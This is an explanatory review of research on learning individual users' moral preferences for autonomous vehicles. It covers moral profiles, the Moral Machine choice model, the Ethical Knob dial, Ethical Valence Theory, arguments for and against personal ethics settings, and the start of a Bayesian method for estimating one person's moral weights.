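# Learning individual moral preferences of users for autonomous vehicle decisions

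## What a moral profile is and which driving decisions it could affect

In an autonomous vehicle, software makes the driving decisions, with or without a person supervising. Many of these decisions divide risk between people. When a car moves left to give a cyclist more room, it comes closer to oncoming traffic, which shifts a little risk from the cyclist to the occupant. Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026) note in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* that for now the designer mainly decides how far the car should go in such trades. Some researchers propose that the occupant should have a say too, and that the vehicle should learn the occupant's moral preferences in advance. A person's moral preferences are their rankings of outcomes or actions on moral grounds, such as whose risk should fall first. No car now on sale appears to learn these preferences, so the evidence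 comes from surveys, simulators, robots and other fields.

A moral profile is a stored, lasting description of one person's moral preferences that software can apply to new situations. Some authors call it an "ethical profile". *A Self-Negotiation Framework for Ethical Decision-Making during Task Interruptions in Service Robots* (Reichert, Memon and colleagues, 2026) gives a concrete format, tested on a simulated robot rather than a car. Each user ranks, from 1 to 5, a set of dispositions, which are tendencies to act in a certain way in certain circumstances. In the paper's example, Alice gives a 5 to letting people with health conditions go first, a 4 to people with a small child and a 2 to elderly people. Another user, Bob, gives elderly people a 4. The robot keeps these ranks separate from the user's status, which covers temporary facts such as being in a hurry.

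A momentary judgement is what a person chooses, says or signals in a particular situation, and it may differ from their profile. Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025), in *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, presented 18 experts with a scenario in which a commuter with an important meeting sits in an automated car behind a cyclist riding at half the car's speed. A solid double yellow line forbids overtaking, there is no safe passing zone in sight, and the opposite lane is empty. Suppose the commuter is Maria, who filled in a questionnaire a month ago and put cyclists' safety well above her own punctuality. This morning she tells the car to overtake, although her profile favours waiting. It isn't obvious which should carry more weight, because she may later regret the order, or she may have noticed something the questionnaire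 never covered, such as the cyclist waving her past.

### The rare crash and the everyday division of risk

Public debate has mostly concerned unavoidable crashes, in which the brakes fail, somebody will die whatever the car does, and the software determines who. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018), in *The Moral Machine experiment*, a very large online study of such crashes, write that their frequency is extremely hard to estimate, partly because drivers who die can't report whether they faced a dilemma. They add that cars will also have to divide risk among people on the road in the more common situations where harm is possible but not certain.

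That second kind of decision comes up on every trip. *Your (Future) Car's Moral Compass*, a Behavioral Scientist article by one of the Moral Machine researchers, describes a car with a truck on its left and a cyclist on its right. Each small shift within the lane moves a tiny risk from one road user to another, and over millions of miles these risks add up to deaths. Cyclists might account for 80 percent of the related deaths and the car's own passengers for 20 percent with one car model, and the reverse with another. *CHARTOPOLIS* (Ulhas, Ravichander and colleagues, 2022), which describes a test track for miniature robot cars, argues that drivers take ethical stances continually. Some law-abiding drivers follow closely and others hang back, and an observer may judge the aggressive driver less ethical without ever seeing a dilemma.

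Two simulation studies show that such choices change how a car drives. In *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025), a car follows a cyclist on a two-lane road with dense oncoming traffic. Without ethical constraints, the car tries to overtake and leaves an uncomfortably small gap, whereas with them it stays behind the cyclist at a distance.

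Tolksdorf and colleagues simulated 683 traffic scenarios with a planner that could minimise one of three quantities:

- the egoistic cost, which is the risk as the car estimates it for itself
- the altruistic cost, which is the risk from the other road users' point of view
- the collective cost, which is the average of the two

In a left turn at a T-junction, the egoistic car went before another vehicle arrived, while the altruistic and collective cars stopped to let it pass. Across all scenarios, switching from egoistic to collective raised the car's own risk cost by 7.5 to 8.7 percent and lowered the risk cost of every other road user by 8.4 to 22.3 percent. The purely altruistic car had the highest total risk because it took so much on itself. Unlike real drivers, the other vehicles in the simulation didn't react to the car.

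These three settings are points on one scale. If *a* is the weight given to other people's risk, the planner minimises (1 − *a*) × egoistic cost + *a* × altruistic cost, with *a* equal to 0, 1 or ½. A moral profile could supply a value of *a* for each user. A manufacturer could also let the owner choose the value directly through a personal ethics setting, which would not require learning the owner's preferences.

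People face unavoidable crashes too rarely for a car to learn from how they handle them, so a profile for crashes has to rest on hypothetical questions, and there is no time to ask the occupant during the crash itself. In everyday driving, the car can observe behaviour regularly, and the occupant often has a few seconds to object. A proposal to combine a profile with judgements made in the moment therefore makes most sense for everyday decisions, such as those involving the cyclist and the junction, although most research on moral preferences about cars concerns crashes.

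### A weighted sum and a logistic curve

Most methods for learning a moral profile share one model of choice. Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making*, set it out for crash dilemmas. They describe each outcome by a list of features: how many of the people spared are young, how many are doctors, how many were crossing on a red light, and so on. Each person has a weight for every feature, a number saying how much that feature counts in the person's choices. The value of an outcome is the sum of its features, each multiplied by its weight:

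*u*(A) = *w*₁*f*₁(A) + *w*₂*f*₂(A) + …

The chance that the person picks outcome A over outcome B depends only on the difference between the two values, through the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*u*(A) − *u*(B))))

In an invented example, a person's weights are 0.8 for each human life spared, another 0.4 if that life is the car's passenger, and −0.3 for each spared pedestrian who was crossing on red. A car with failed brakes can swerve, killing its one passenger, or stay on course, killing two pedestrians who are crossing on green. Swerving spares the pedestrians and is worth 2 × 0.8 = 1.6, while staying on course spares the passenger and is worth 0.8 + 0.4 = 1.2. The difference is 0.4, so the formula gives a 60 percent chance that this person chooses to swerve. If the two pedestrians were crossing on red, swerving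 would be worth 1.0 and the chance would drop to 45 percent. With five pedestrians crossing on green, it would be 94 percent.

The model gives a probability rather than a definite choice because people are inconsistent and no list of features is complete. Doubling every weight in the example doesn't change how the person ranks the outcomes, but it raises the probability from 60 to 69 percent. So the ratios between the weights describe what the person values, and their overall size describes how reliably the person acts on those values. The same arithmetic would work for Maria and the cyclist, with passing distance and minutes lost as the features. Inferring one person's weights from a handful of answers is harder and needs more than these two formulas.

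### The Moral Machine

Kim and colleagues used data from the Moral Machine, a website that shows visitors an autonomous vehicle about to crash and asks them to click on the outcome they prefer. Each session has 13 dilemmas with two options each, usually to stay on course or to swerve. The people and animals at risk come from 20 character types, such as a girl, an elderly man, a doctor or a dog. The scenarios vary nine factors, including age, sex, social status, the number of lives, whether the pedestrians are crossing legally and whether the potential victims are inside or outside the car.

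Awad and colleagues analysed 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer and the young over the old. The probability of being spared was 0.49 higher for young characters than for old ones. The preference for pedestrians over passengers was weak. Almost half a million respondents also reported their age, education, gender, income, politics and religion. None of these traits shifted any preference by as much as 0.1 or reversed its direction. A carmaker therefore could not infer much about a buyer's moral profile from demographics and would have to ask the buyer or observe the buyer's behaviour.

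Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling*, tested how well a weighted sum describes these choices, using about 12.5 million decisions in which an empty car must hit one of two groups of pedestrians. With one weight for each character type, the model predicted 73.2 percent of choices that it had not seen in training. Extra weights for swerving and for crossing illegally raised this to 76.3 percent, and a neural network with the same information reached 77.4 percent. The weighted sum is nearly as accurate as the network overall, but it fails badly in some dilemmas. In one, the car is heading for a pregnant woman who is crossing illegally, and can swerve into a cat that is crossing legally. Respondents saved the woman 77.9 percent of the time, but the model predicted 41.1 percent, because the penalties for crossing illegally and for swerving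 added up to more than the difference between a woman and a cat. When the choice is between a human and an animal, most people apparently decide on that basis alone. After Agrawal and colleagues added features for this and five other types of dilemma, the model's accuracy rose to 77.1 percent.

None of these models had information about who was answering. Some of the remaining error is presumably disagreement between people, which a personal profile might capture. Researchers still use the approach mostly for groups. For example, *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026) describes each country in the Moral Machine data by 24 such weights.

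The two-option format is a more serious worry. In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) gave some American and British participants the usual forced choice and gave others a third option, to treat both groups of people at risk equally. When participants had to choose between men and women, 87.7 percent saved the women. When the third option was available, 97.9 percent chose it. In the choice model, the first result implies a difference in value of about 2 between a woman and a man, and the second implies a weight of zero on gender. The same person could therefore get two very different profiles depending on how the questionnaire was designed. The Moral Machine researcher in Behavioral Scientist also warns against treating the results as instructions to programmers, since the public can be biased or ill-informed.

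### What people approve of and what they would buy

Even a perfect questionnaire would run into a problem that Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2015) described in *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, published in *Science* in 2016. They ran six online surveys of US residents, who were paid 25 cents each and were not a representative sample. *Driving on autopilot*, Science in the Classroom's annotated edition of the published paper, gives a total of 1,928 participants.

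| Study | Participants | What the survey asked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 182 | Is it more moral to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians? How should cars behave, from 0 (protect the passenger at all costs) to 100 (minimise casualties)? | 76% said yes; median rating 85 |
| 2 | 451 | The same sacrifice, with 1 to 100 pedestrians at stake | 23% approved when it saved one pedestrian; approval rose with the number saved, to about the level of study 1 |
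| 3 | 259 | How likely are you to buy each kind of car, if a family member rides with you? (1 to 100) | Median 50 for a car that protects its passengers, 19 for one that minimises casualties |
| 4 | 267 | Divide 100 points between algorithms, by morality, for other people's cars and for your own purchase | The car that kills its passenger to save ten got a median of 50, 50 and 33 |
| 5 | 376 | Should the law enforce such sacrifices? (0 to 100) | Average agreement below the midpoint in every scenario |
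| 6 | 393 | How likely are you to buy a car with and without such a regulation? | Median 21 with it, 59 without |

Bonnefon and colleagues found that people approved of cars that sacrifice their passengers to save more lives and were glad for others to own them, but preferred not to ride in one themselves. They call this a social dilemma because everyone would be better off if all cars minimised casualties, but each person gains by riding in one that doesn't.

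This result makes "the user's preference" ambiguous. A participant in study 4 could calmly give one answer about what is moral and, within minutes, a different one about what to buy. Both answers are considered, so a designer can't choose between them by trusting the considered view over the hurried one, as they might hope to do with Maria's conflict. If the software stores the moral judgment, the user may end up with a car they would not have bought. If it learns from purchases or from the settings people choose for themselves, it will record a good deal of self-interest as moral preference, and participants said they didn't want a road full of such cars.

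The gap may be narrower than these surveys suggest. Bonnefon and colleagues warned that they had measured public opinion at the very beginning of a new issue. In *Hands Off the Wheel, Hands Off the Choice?*, Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) had 1,032 Koreans choose between cars that also differed in price, accident probability and who is liable after an accident. Whether the car protected the driver or the pedestrian had no significant effect on their choices, while safety and liability mattered a lot. This is consistent with buyers hardly thinking about crash ethics when they have other things to compare. Krügel and Uhl asked a representative German sample about ordinary traffic, where a manoeuvre changes risks and nobody is certain to die, and found people willing to take some risk themselves for the benefit of others. If that holds up, the ambiguity would affect a profile of everyday driving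 less than a profile of crashes.

### Hard and soft ethics

The law limits what a car may do with a moral profile, whatever the profile contains. Much of the work on moral profiles borrows a distinction from the philosopher Luciano Floridi. *Soft Ethics and the Governance of the Digital* (Floridi, 2018) uses "hard ethics" for the moral reasoning that makes or shapes the law, such as the reasoning that helped to end apartheid in South Africa. "Soft ethics" concerns what one ought to do beyond existing regulation, without breaking, changing or bypassing it. It applies only where the law is already broadly good, and only once everyone has complied with the law.

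Floridi mainly had companies and governments in mind when he wrote about soft ethics. Reichert and colleagues apply the idea to individual users, with a robot that obeys the law and, within it, decides by its users' ethical preferences. This changes the meaning somewhat, because Floridi's soft ethics is about what one ought to do, while a user's ranking records only what that user prefers, which could be quite selfish and still legal.

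In Maria's case the double yellow line forbids the car to pull out. If that rule is applied strictly, neither her profile nor her instruction can authorise overtaking, and she can influence only how closely the car follows the cyclist and how soon it passes once the road markings allow. But the framework that Suryana and colleagues drew from their interviews, while putting safety first, permits pragmatic departures from the rules when strict obedience would undermine important values. One of their experts wanted the decision to overtake to reflect the individual passenger's preferences. If a car may sometimes cross the line, the passenger's profile could influence when it does.

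## The ethical knob and the case for one rule for everyone

The most direct way to give someone like Maria a say is a control that she sets herself. Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor (2017), in *The Ethical Knob*, imagine a dial that fixes how an autonomous vehicle behaves in an unavoidable crash. It has three positions:

- altruistic, in which the car always sacrifices its own passengers to save other people
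- impartial, in which all lives count equally and the car minimises the number of deaths
- egoistic, in which the car always saves its own passengers

The passenger can reset the dial for each trip, for instance when a child is on board. The proposal is a thought experiment in legal scholarship, and no car now on sale appears to have such a dial.

The knob's setting matters only if the passenger's life is at stake. When the car must hit either several pedestrians or one passer-by, it hits the one, whatever the setting. A human driver who stayed on course and killed the several pedestrians might escape punishment, because the law may condemn killing someone more than letting people die. Contissa and colleagues argue that this excuse does not apply when someone chooses the car's behaviour in advance, since staying on course is then as deliberate as swerving.

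### The passenger's weight

Because a car in a real crash usually has only probabilities to work with, Contissa and colleagues also describe a continuous dial. It gives the passenger's life a weight *a* between 0 and 1, and the other person's life the remaining 1 − *a*. (In the formula for Tolksdorf's planner, *a* was instead the weight on other people's risk.) For each manoeuvre, the car multiplies the probability of a death by the weight of the life at risk, then chooses the manoeuvre with the smaller result.

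Suppose that swerving kills the passenger with probability 0.3 and staying on course kills a pedestrian with probability 0.5. Swerving then costs 0.3 × *a*, and staying costs 0.5 × (1 − *a*):

| Passenger's weight *a* | Cost of swerving | Cost of staying | The car |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.35 | swerves |
| 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.25 | swerves |
| 0.6 | 0.18 | 0.20 | swerves |
| 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.15 | stays |

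The two costs are equal when 0.3*a* = 0.5 − 0.5*a*, which gives *a* = 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625. The car swerves unless *a* is above this threshold. An owner at 0.5 and an owner at 0.6 get the same behaviour, although the second values their own life one and a half times as much as a stranger's. This helps software that has to estimate an owner's weight, because an error changes what the car does only if the estimate and the true value fall on opposite sides of the threshold.

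The ratio *a* / (1 − *a*) is the largest multiple of their own risk that the owner will impose on somebody else. It is 1.5 when *a* is 0.6, and 19 when *a* is 0.95. Contissa and colleagues use 0.95 to show where the dial becomes alarming. If staying on course is certain to kill a pedestrian and swerving has a 10 percent chance of killing the passenger, the weighted risk is 0.095 for swerving and 0.05 for staying, so the car kills the pedestrian. They doubt that this would be legal and leave it to each legal system to limit how selfish a setting can be. If the dial allows an illegal setting, they would hold the manufacturer liable as well as the passenger.

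When several people are at risk, the car multiplies each cost by the number of people. With two pedestrians in the example, the threshold rises from 0.625 to 0.77. Adding up risks is also a moral choice, but the owner can't change it with the dial. Contissa and colleagues compare it with a rule that Derek Leben drew from the philosopher John Rawls, under which the car minimises the loss of whoever is worst off. If staying on course gives one pedestrian a 0.9 chance of dying and swerving gives each of three passers-by a 0.6 chance, adding up the risks favours staying, with 0.9 expected deaths against 1.8. Leben's rule favours swerving, because the highest individual risk is then 0.6 rather than 0.9. Contissa and colleagues find this hard to accept, since a person who didn't know which of the four they would be should prefer the car to stay. Some owners may still agree with Leben, but a profile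 consisting of one number can't record that preference.

### A dial that the car sets

*A genetic approach to the Ethical Knob* (Iacca, Lagioia and colleagues, 2020) has software set the dial instead of the passenger. In its simulations, cars learn from collisions which position best balances passengers' ethical preferences and social values. According to CartaBinaria's *Lesson 5_Ethical_Knob*, student notes on a lecture about the method, the position now expresses the car's own assessment of how much each side's life should count in the crash at hand, where it used to express the passenger's attitude. That attitude is now only one input to the assessment.

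Each simulated car is a neural network, a program whose many internal numbers determine how it turns inputs into an output. The learning runs as follows:

1. The network receives a description of the crash: how many pedestrians there are and how badly the car might hurt them, who the passengers are and how badly a swerve might hurt them, and which moral attitude the passenger has selected.
2. It puts out a position for the dial, and this position makes the car either turn or go straight.
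3. A fitness function scores the result. The score takes in the passenger's own attitude, legal sanctions and social norms.
4. A genetic algorithm, a search method modelled on natural selection, picks the networks with the best scores and uses them to produce the next generation. The first generation behaves at random, and the later ones do better.

The social part of the score compares the car's choice with what the average car would do. The car gets a reward if it turns to spare the pedestrians when the average car would go straight, and a penalty if it goes straight when the average car would turn. Sacrifice therefore earns more in a selfish population than in a generous one.

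La Forgia, another student, described how Iacca and colleagues evaluated the networks. They counted how often a network's dial position led to the action with the better score, and sorted the errors by whether the car wrongly turned or wrongly failed to turn. They also compared the number of victims with that of three reference cars: one that always minimises victims, one that always takes the action with the best score, and one that always maximises victims. The second car can differ from the first because the score also counts the passenger's attitude. According to La Forgia, they concluded that cars can converge on socially valuable behaviour if the sanctions and rewards are right.

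*The Ethical Knob*, a set of lecture slides by Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor with the same title as the 2017 paper, reports an early simulation of 1,000 cars, each with a dial that starts at a random setting and changes with experience over 1,000 rounds. The simulation attached a penalty to individual choices, which could stand for a fine, an insurance premium or a bad conscience. The population became altruistic when the penalty was high and quickly became egoistic when it was low. Whoever sets the penalty therefore largely determines what the cars learn, and a network that agrees with the score 99 times out of 100 has learned the designers' incentives rather than a moral truth.

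The learned dial also doesn't learn the passenger's moral preferences. The passenger selects an attitude, and the dial works out how to act on it. To serve as a moral profile, it would need a separate method for finding out that attitude. Its useful contribution is a structure for making decisions that combines a stored preference with the facts of the situation and the penalties society imposes.

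More recent work learns from people instead of simulated penalties. *The Ethical Decision Head* (2026) adds a component to a car's software after its main training and trains it by reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the behaviours people prefer. The component has a utilitarian version, which minimises casualties, and a Kantian one, which never uses a person merely as a means, whatever the outcome. The designers choose the moral framework for each version before they collect any feedback.

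### The ready-made profiles of Ethical Valence Theory

In *Ethical Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, Evans, de Moura and colleagues (2020) offer a few ready-made rules instead of a knob. Under their Ethical Valence Theory, everyone on the road has a claim not to be harmed by the car, and the claim is stronger the worse the injury would be. Each person also has a valence, a rank that reflects how much priority the public thinks that kind of road user deserves. Age or occupation could in principle raise or lower it. Germany's ethics commission rules out distinctions by personal features, which would leave little more than categories such as pedestrian and cyclist, perhaps ordered by vulnerability.

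What Evans and colleagues call a "moral profile" is the rule that settles conflicts between these claims. The term is confusing, because such a rule describes how a car decides and doesn't record what a particular person prefers. They give two examples:

- The risk-averse altruist favours the person with the highest valence, as long as the risk to the passenger is not severe.
- The threshold egoist favours the passenger, as long as the risk to someone with a higher valence is not severe.

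Evans and colleagues measure severity by the change in speed at impact, and typically count an injury as severe once the chance of serious harm reaches about 10 percent. For a pedestrian, the threshold is 25 km/h (6.94 metres per second). For a car occupant, it is 28 km/h in a frontal crash and 20 km/h when the impact is on the occupant's own side.

Suppose a car can either hit a pedestrian, who has the higher valence, or swerve head-on into a barrier. If it would hit the pedestrian at 30 km/h or the barrier at 20 km/h, only the pedestrian's injury would be severe, and the car swerves under both the altruist and egoist profiles. If the speeds are reversed, only the passenger's injury would be severe, and both profiles protect the passenger. When both injuries would be mild, the profiles differ, and the car swerves under the altruist profile but not under the egoist one. When both would be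 severe, the rules, taken literally, reverse this, so the altruist profile protects the passenger and the egoist profile protects the pedestrian. A buyer who chose a profile by its name could easily get the opposite of what they wanted in the worst crashes.

The continuous dial has no such thresholds, so a small increase in the pedestrian's risk, or a second pedestrian, can always change its decision. Ethical Valence Theory is designed not to add up claims, so five pedestrians with moderate claims don't together outweigh one passenger with a strong one. An owner who thinks the number of people matters would find neither profile acceptable, and an owner who rejects adding up claims would object to the dial.

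A short menu is practical for a system that learns preferences, because a few answers might be enough to tell whether someone is closer to the altruist or the egoist. Learning a precise value of *a* would take many more. But the theory doesn't cover everyday driving, because it applies only when every available action would endanger the passengers, endanger someone else or break a traffic rule. Maria's car can wait behind the cyclist without doing any of these, so neither profile would apply.

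### Gogoll and Müller's prisoner's dilemma

Gogoll and Müller argued in 2016 that owners should not be able to choose their car's ethics setting. As Contissa and colleagues summarise the argument, a personal ethics setting would lead to outcomes that society doesn't want, and a mandatory one that minimises the risk of harm is in everyone's considered interest. The mandatory setting would sometimes require a car to sacrifice its own occupant to save more people.

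Their central reason is that personal settings would create a prisoner's dilemma. In this kind of situation, each person does better by acting selfishly whatever the others do, yet everyone ends up worse off than if nobody had. Invented numbers show how it works. Two owners share the roads, and each figure is an owner's risk of dying, in some small unit:

| | Second owner impartial | Second owner selfish |
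|---|---|---|
| **First owner impartial** | 10 for each | 13 for the first, 9 for the second |
| **First owner selfish** | 9 for the first, 13 for the second | 12 for each |

Switching from the impartial to the selfish setting cuts the first owner's risk from 10 to 9 if the second owner is impartial, and from 13 to 12 if the second is selfish. The same is true for the second owner, so both choose the selfish setting and face a risk of 12. An owner who switches back alone raises their own risk to 13. A rule requiring the impartial setting for both would lower each owner's risk to 10, so a selfish owner has good reason to vote for it.

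The argument also holds for a large population. Suppose that a share *s* of the other owners are selfish and that risk rises in proportion to *s*. An impartial owner then faces a risk of 10 + 3*s* and a selfish one 9 + 3*s*. Whatever *s* is, an owner who turns selfish lowers their own risk by 1 unit and raises the risk to other people by 3 units in total. The logic is sound given these numbers, so the dispute is about whether they are realistic.

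### How selfish owners would be

The best evidence that owners would choose selfishly comes from Bonnefon and colleagues, who found that people admire cars that sacrifice their passengers but would rather not buy one. *Personal ethical settings for driverless cars and the utility paradox* (Takaguchi, Kappes and colleagues, 2022) cites a similar survey of 580 people in China, who were willing to pay more for a car that saves its occupants.

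Both surveys asked about crashes in which somebody is sure to die. When a manoeuvre only shifted risks, Krügel and Uhl's German respondents accepted some risk to themselves for others' sake. In a driving-simulator study with 40 people in Germany, which Takaguchi and colleagues also list, participants likewise made more altruistic choices when their own chances of survival were higher. In their review *Moral Decision Making*, Martin, Kusev and colleagues (2021) write that the gap between what people judge right and what they choose disappears once a dilemma gives them access to everyone's perspective.

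Owners who care only partly about others can still avoid the dilemma. In the example, an owner who switches to the selfish setting gains 1 unit and harms others by 3. Anyone who cares about other people's safety more than a third as much as their own will therefore prefer the impartial setting, and if most owners are like that, a mandate is mostly unnecessary. The threshold depends on the numbers. If the selfish setting gained the owner 2 units and harmed others by 3, an owner would have to care more than two thirds as much.

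The amount of harm a selfish setting does therefore matters as much as the number of people who want one. The simulations by Tolksdorf and colleagues give some support to the pattern in the table, but we can't take the table's numbers from them because their results are percentages of different baselines.

The prisoner's dilemma doesn't describe pedestrians well, because it assumes that both parties choose a setting and that each gains from the other's restraint. A person who never rides in a car has nothing to give up and bears more risk when owners are selfish. A person who always rides and never walks might gain if every car put its passengers first. For these people, the case for a mandate rests on fairness to those outside the car, which is a good reason but a different one from mutual advantage.

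Even if owners are selfish, a price might work as well as a ban. Contissa and colleagues expect insurers to charge more for egoistic settings, because these make injuries to third parties more likely. In the example, a surcharge removes the temptation for any owner who minds it more than 1 unit of risk. High costs likewise made the population altruistic in their early simulation. But a rich owner may not mind the surcharge. It would let some people buy the right to endanger others, and it would compensate a pedestrian's family only after the pedestrian had died.

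### Settings and the number of buyers

Takaguchi and colleagues raise a different problem, which they call the utility paradox. If driverless cars are much safer than human drivers, the rule that saves the most lives in a crash could lead to more deaths overall by putting people off buying driverless cars.

Invented numbers can show how a mandate could increase risk by deterring only a few buyers. Suppose that a human-driven car carries a risk of 100, a driverless car 12 if all owners choose selfish settings, and 10 under a mandate. If 90 percent of people buy a driverless car when they can choose its setting, the average risk is 0.9 × 12 + 0.1 × 100 = 20.8. Under the mandate, the average is also 20.8 if 88 percent buy, so the mandate increases the average risk if it reduces the share of buyers by more than 2 percentage points. The calculation applies only while people can still choose to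 drive themselves, and it would favour free choice less if selfish settings carried a risk above 12.

Takaguchi and colleagues ran the same online survey in Britain and Japan to find out what buyers would do. They recruited volunteers through crowdworking sites and analysed 186 British responses from spring 2021 and 346 Japanese responses from the following winter. Neither sample was representative; 64 percent of British participants were women.

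Participants first read that driverless cars would cut accidents by 90 to 94 percent. They imagined that in ten years such a car would cost the same as an ordinary one, and rated from 1 to 7 how likely they were to buy it. Then they chose whether their own car's program should save the pedestrians, save the occupants or save the greater number. A random choice was also available. They answered again while imagining a young relative who would often be a passenger, and then a relative who would often be a pedestrian. Next they rated, for each of the three programs, how likely they were to buy a car if the law required that program in all cars. They also said which program should apply to everyone.

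Most British respondents wanted a car that would save the greater number or their own family members, while the Japanese respondents preferred to save pedestrians. In both countries, people were less willing to buy a car with a mandated program than one that let them choose, and Takaguchi and colleagues conclude that a personal ethics setting would bring the highest uptake. The Japanese result complicates Gogoll and Müller's argument, because people who want to save pedestrians would not necessarily choose selfish settings.

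The survey's design leaves some doubt about the size of the effect. Participants gave their first rating before reading anything about who dies in a crash, and rated the mandated cars afterwards. To the extent that the comparison relies on that first rating, part of the drop may come from the unpleasant subject rather than the loss of choice. Respondents also knew that no real money was involved. The Korean choice experiment suggests that crash ethics may matter little to buyers who have other things to compare.

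The final part of the British and Japanese survey measured moral preferences in money. Participants chose between pairs of cars with different programs and prices, from £15,000 to £23,000 in the British version, and a statistical model was used to estimate the value of each program in thousands of pounds. Suppose that for one person a car that saves its occupants is worth £3,000 less than one that saves the greater number. That person will probably still buy the first car if it is £4,000 cheaper. This method puts a moral preference on the same scale as a buyer's other concerns, which a questionnaire about right and wrong doesn't do.

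*Choosing Ethics Over Morals* surveyed 1,473 students, staff and other employees at a university about whether a car's artificial intelligence should learn its owner's personal morals or adopt society's ethics. The owner's morals were the choice of 54.4 percent, and 45.6 percent chose society's ethics. People who preferred society's ethics were more familiar with autonomous vehicles and more willing to adopt them, but the link with willingness to adopt was not statistically significant after controlling for age, gender, race and general attitudes to the cars.

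Takaguchi and colleagues measured how people react to a mandate, while respondents to the campus survey stated a preference without having the option taken away, so the two results are compatible. But the survey result does count against the simple explanation that people hold back from these cars because the cars don't share their morals. The near-even split is also hard to interpret, since respondents had no middle option, such as society's rules with some room for the owner's preferences. Those who chose "personal morals" may have pictured a car that drives as considerately as they do, and forgotten that other people's cars would learn from their own owners.

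### Autonomy and the two halves of the dial

Some defenders of personal settings would keep them even if they had no effect on sales. Jason Millar, whom Contissa and colleagues quote, regards a car that makes moral choices as its owner's moral proxy, and concludes that designers should leave such choices to the user where they reasonably can. Ordinary driving offers some support for this view, since nobody today orders a driver to hit a wall to save two strangers.

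This argument is much stronger for altruistic settings than for selfish ones. An owner who sets *a* to 0.3 accepts extra danger for strangers' benefit, and it's hard to see why the law should stop them. An owner who sets it to 0.8 puts up to four times their own risk on people who never agreed to it, and respect for the owner's autonomy can't justify that on its own. A mandate could therefore set a maximum rather than a single value. A maximum of 0.5 would remove the selfish options in Gogoll and Müller's table but still allow the altruistic ones. Even then, altruistic settings are unproblematic only when the owner rides alone, since a father who chooses 0.3 with two children in the back also reduces their safety.

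Evans and colleagues would probably find a maximum of 0.5 too strict. They think that a passenger may reasonably expect some partiality from a car that acts on their behalf, especially towards their family, and that people won't trust a car that shows none. They treat the passenger's special position as one consideration among several, which suggests a maximum somewhat above 0.5 and far below 0.95. The exact maximum is a political question that neither the theory nor the surveys settle.

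### Responsibility for a setting

A dial moves responsibility for the basic moral choice from the manufacturer to the user. Contissa and colleagues count this as an advantage, partly because of the legal defence of necessity. A driver who kills a pedestrian to save their own life may escape punishment if the danger was present and unavoidable and the act was proportionate. A programmer who writes the same choice into a car is in no danger, so it is doubtful that the defence covers them. With a dial, the person who chooses is again the one in danger, so Contissa and colleagues think the defence may apply. The user could still owe compensation to the victim's family.

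The argument seems too generous to the user. The law is lenient with the driver in part because they face immediate death, whereas Maria might set her dial at home, in no danger. Contissa and colleagues accept that choosing in advance removes the driver's other excuse, that of merely having let people die, so it's odd that it should leave the excuse of necessity intact. They do admit that the necessity excuse may fail for extreme settings, as when an owner's weight of 0.99 leads the car to kill someone for certain to avoid a 2 percent risk to the owner.

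It seems morally right to hold Maria responsible for a setting that she understood and chose freely, as we hold people responsible for instructions they give to others. She is less responsible if she left the dial at the factory setting, because the manufacturer then made most of the choice. The car itself can't bear the remaining responsibility. Evans, de Moura and colleagues (2023), in *Automated Driving Without Ethics*, argue that such a machine neither understands what its numbers mean nor makes ethical decisions, so its "ethics" consists of limits that people impose on it.

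Responsibility is harder to assign when software learns the setting. Suppose that software watches Maria drive for a year, infers a weight of 0.7 and uses it in a crash. She never picked that number and might have been ashamed of it. She may have driven close to cyclists out of inattention, which is weak evidence that she places little value on their lives. If the car had shown her the number, explained what it would do in a few typical situations and asked her to confirm it, she would be in much the same position as someone who had set the dial by hand. If the car never showed her the number, most of the responsibility would return to the company that decided how to interpret her driving.

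## What thirteen answers reveal about one person's moral weights

Before Maria can confirm a weight that her car shows her, software has to estimate it from something she has said or done. The logistic model calculates the chance of each answer from a person's weights, so building a profile means using the model in reverse to estimate the weights from the answers. A Moral Machine session supplies 13 answers, too few to determine the 18 weights that Kim and colleagues use to describe each person, so their method also uses other people's answers. The evidence on how well this works comes from online surveys and simulated respondents, not from cars.

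### From characters to features

Kim and colleagues first record each outcome as a list of 24 numbers. Most of these count the characters who would survive, and the rest describe circumstances such as how many of them were crossing on red. If an outcome spares two elderly men and one elderly woman, all crossing on red, the list has a 2 for elderly men, a 1 for elderly women and a 3 for the red light.

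An 18-by-24 table of zeros and ones then converts the characters into abstract features. Each elderly man adds 1 to "old" and 1 to "male", and the example outcome scores 3 on "old", 2 on "male" and 1 on "female". The conversion is *f* = *Aθ*, where *θ* is the list of 24 numbers, *A* is the table and *f* is the list of 18 features that the person's weights multiply.

This step speeds up learning because an answer about an elderly man is now also evidence of how the respondent values elderly women. The drawback is that a female doctor's value is just the sum of the values for "female", "doctor" and her other features, even if the respondent values the combination more. The designers also fill in the table by hand. Kim and colleagues suggest that software could one day learn the features too, as children seem to do.

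### The group norm as a first guess

The second step is to treat each person as a member of a group whose members resemble one another to some degree. The average weights of the group are the group norm. Kim and colleagues assume that the weights of person *i* follow a normal distribution, the bell curve, around that norm:

*wᵢ* ~ Normal(*w*ᵍ, *Σ*ᵍ)

Here *w*ᵍ is the group norm, a list of 18 average weights, and *Σ*ᵍ is the covariance matrix, an 18-by-18 table. The diagonal entries of the matrix are the variances of the weights, which are large where the group disagrees. The other entries show which weights tend to be high or low together.

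Nobody tells the software the norm or the covariance matrix in advance. It infers them together with everybody's personal weights, using Bayes' rule:

P(weights, norm, covariance | answers) ∝ P(answers | weights) × P(weights | norm, covariance) × P(norm) × P(covariance)

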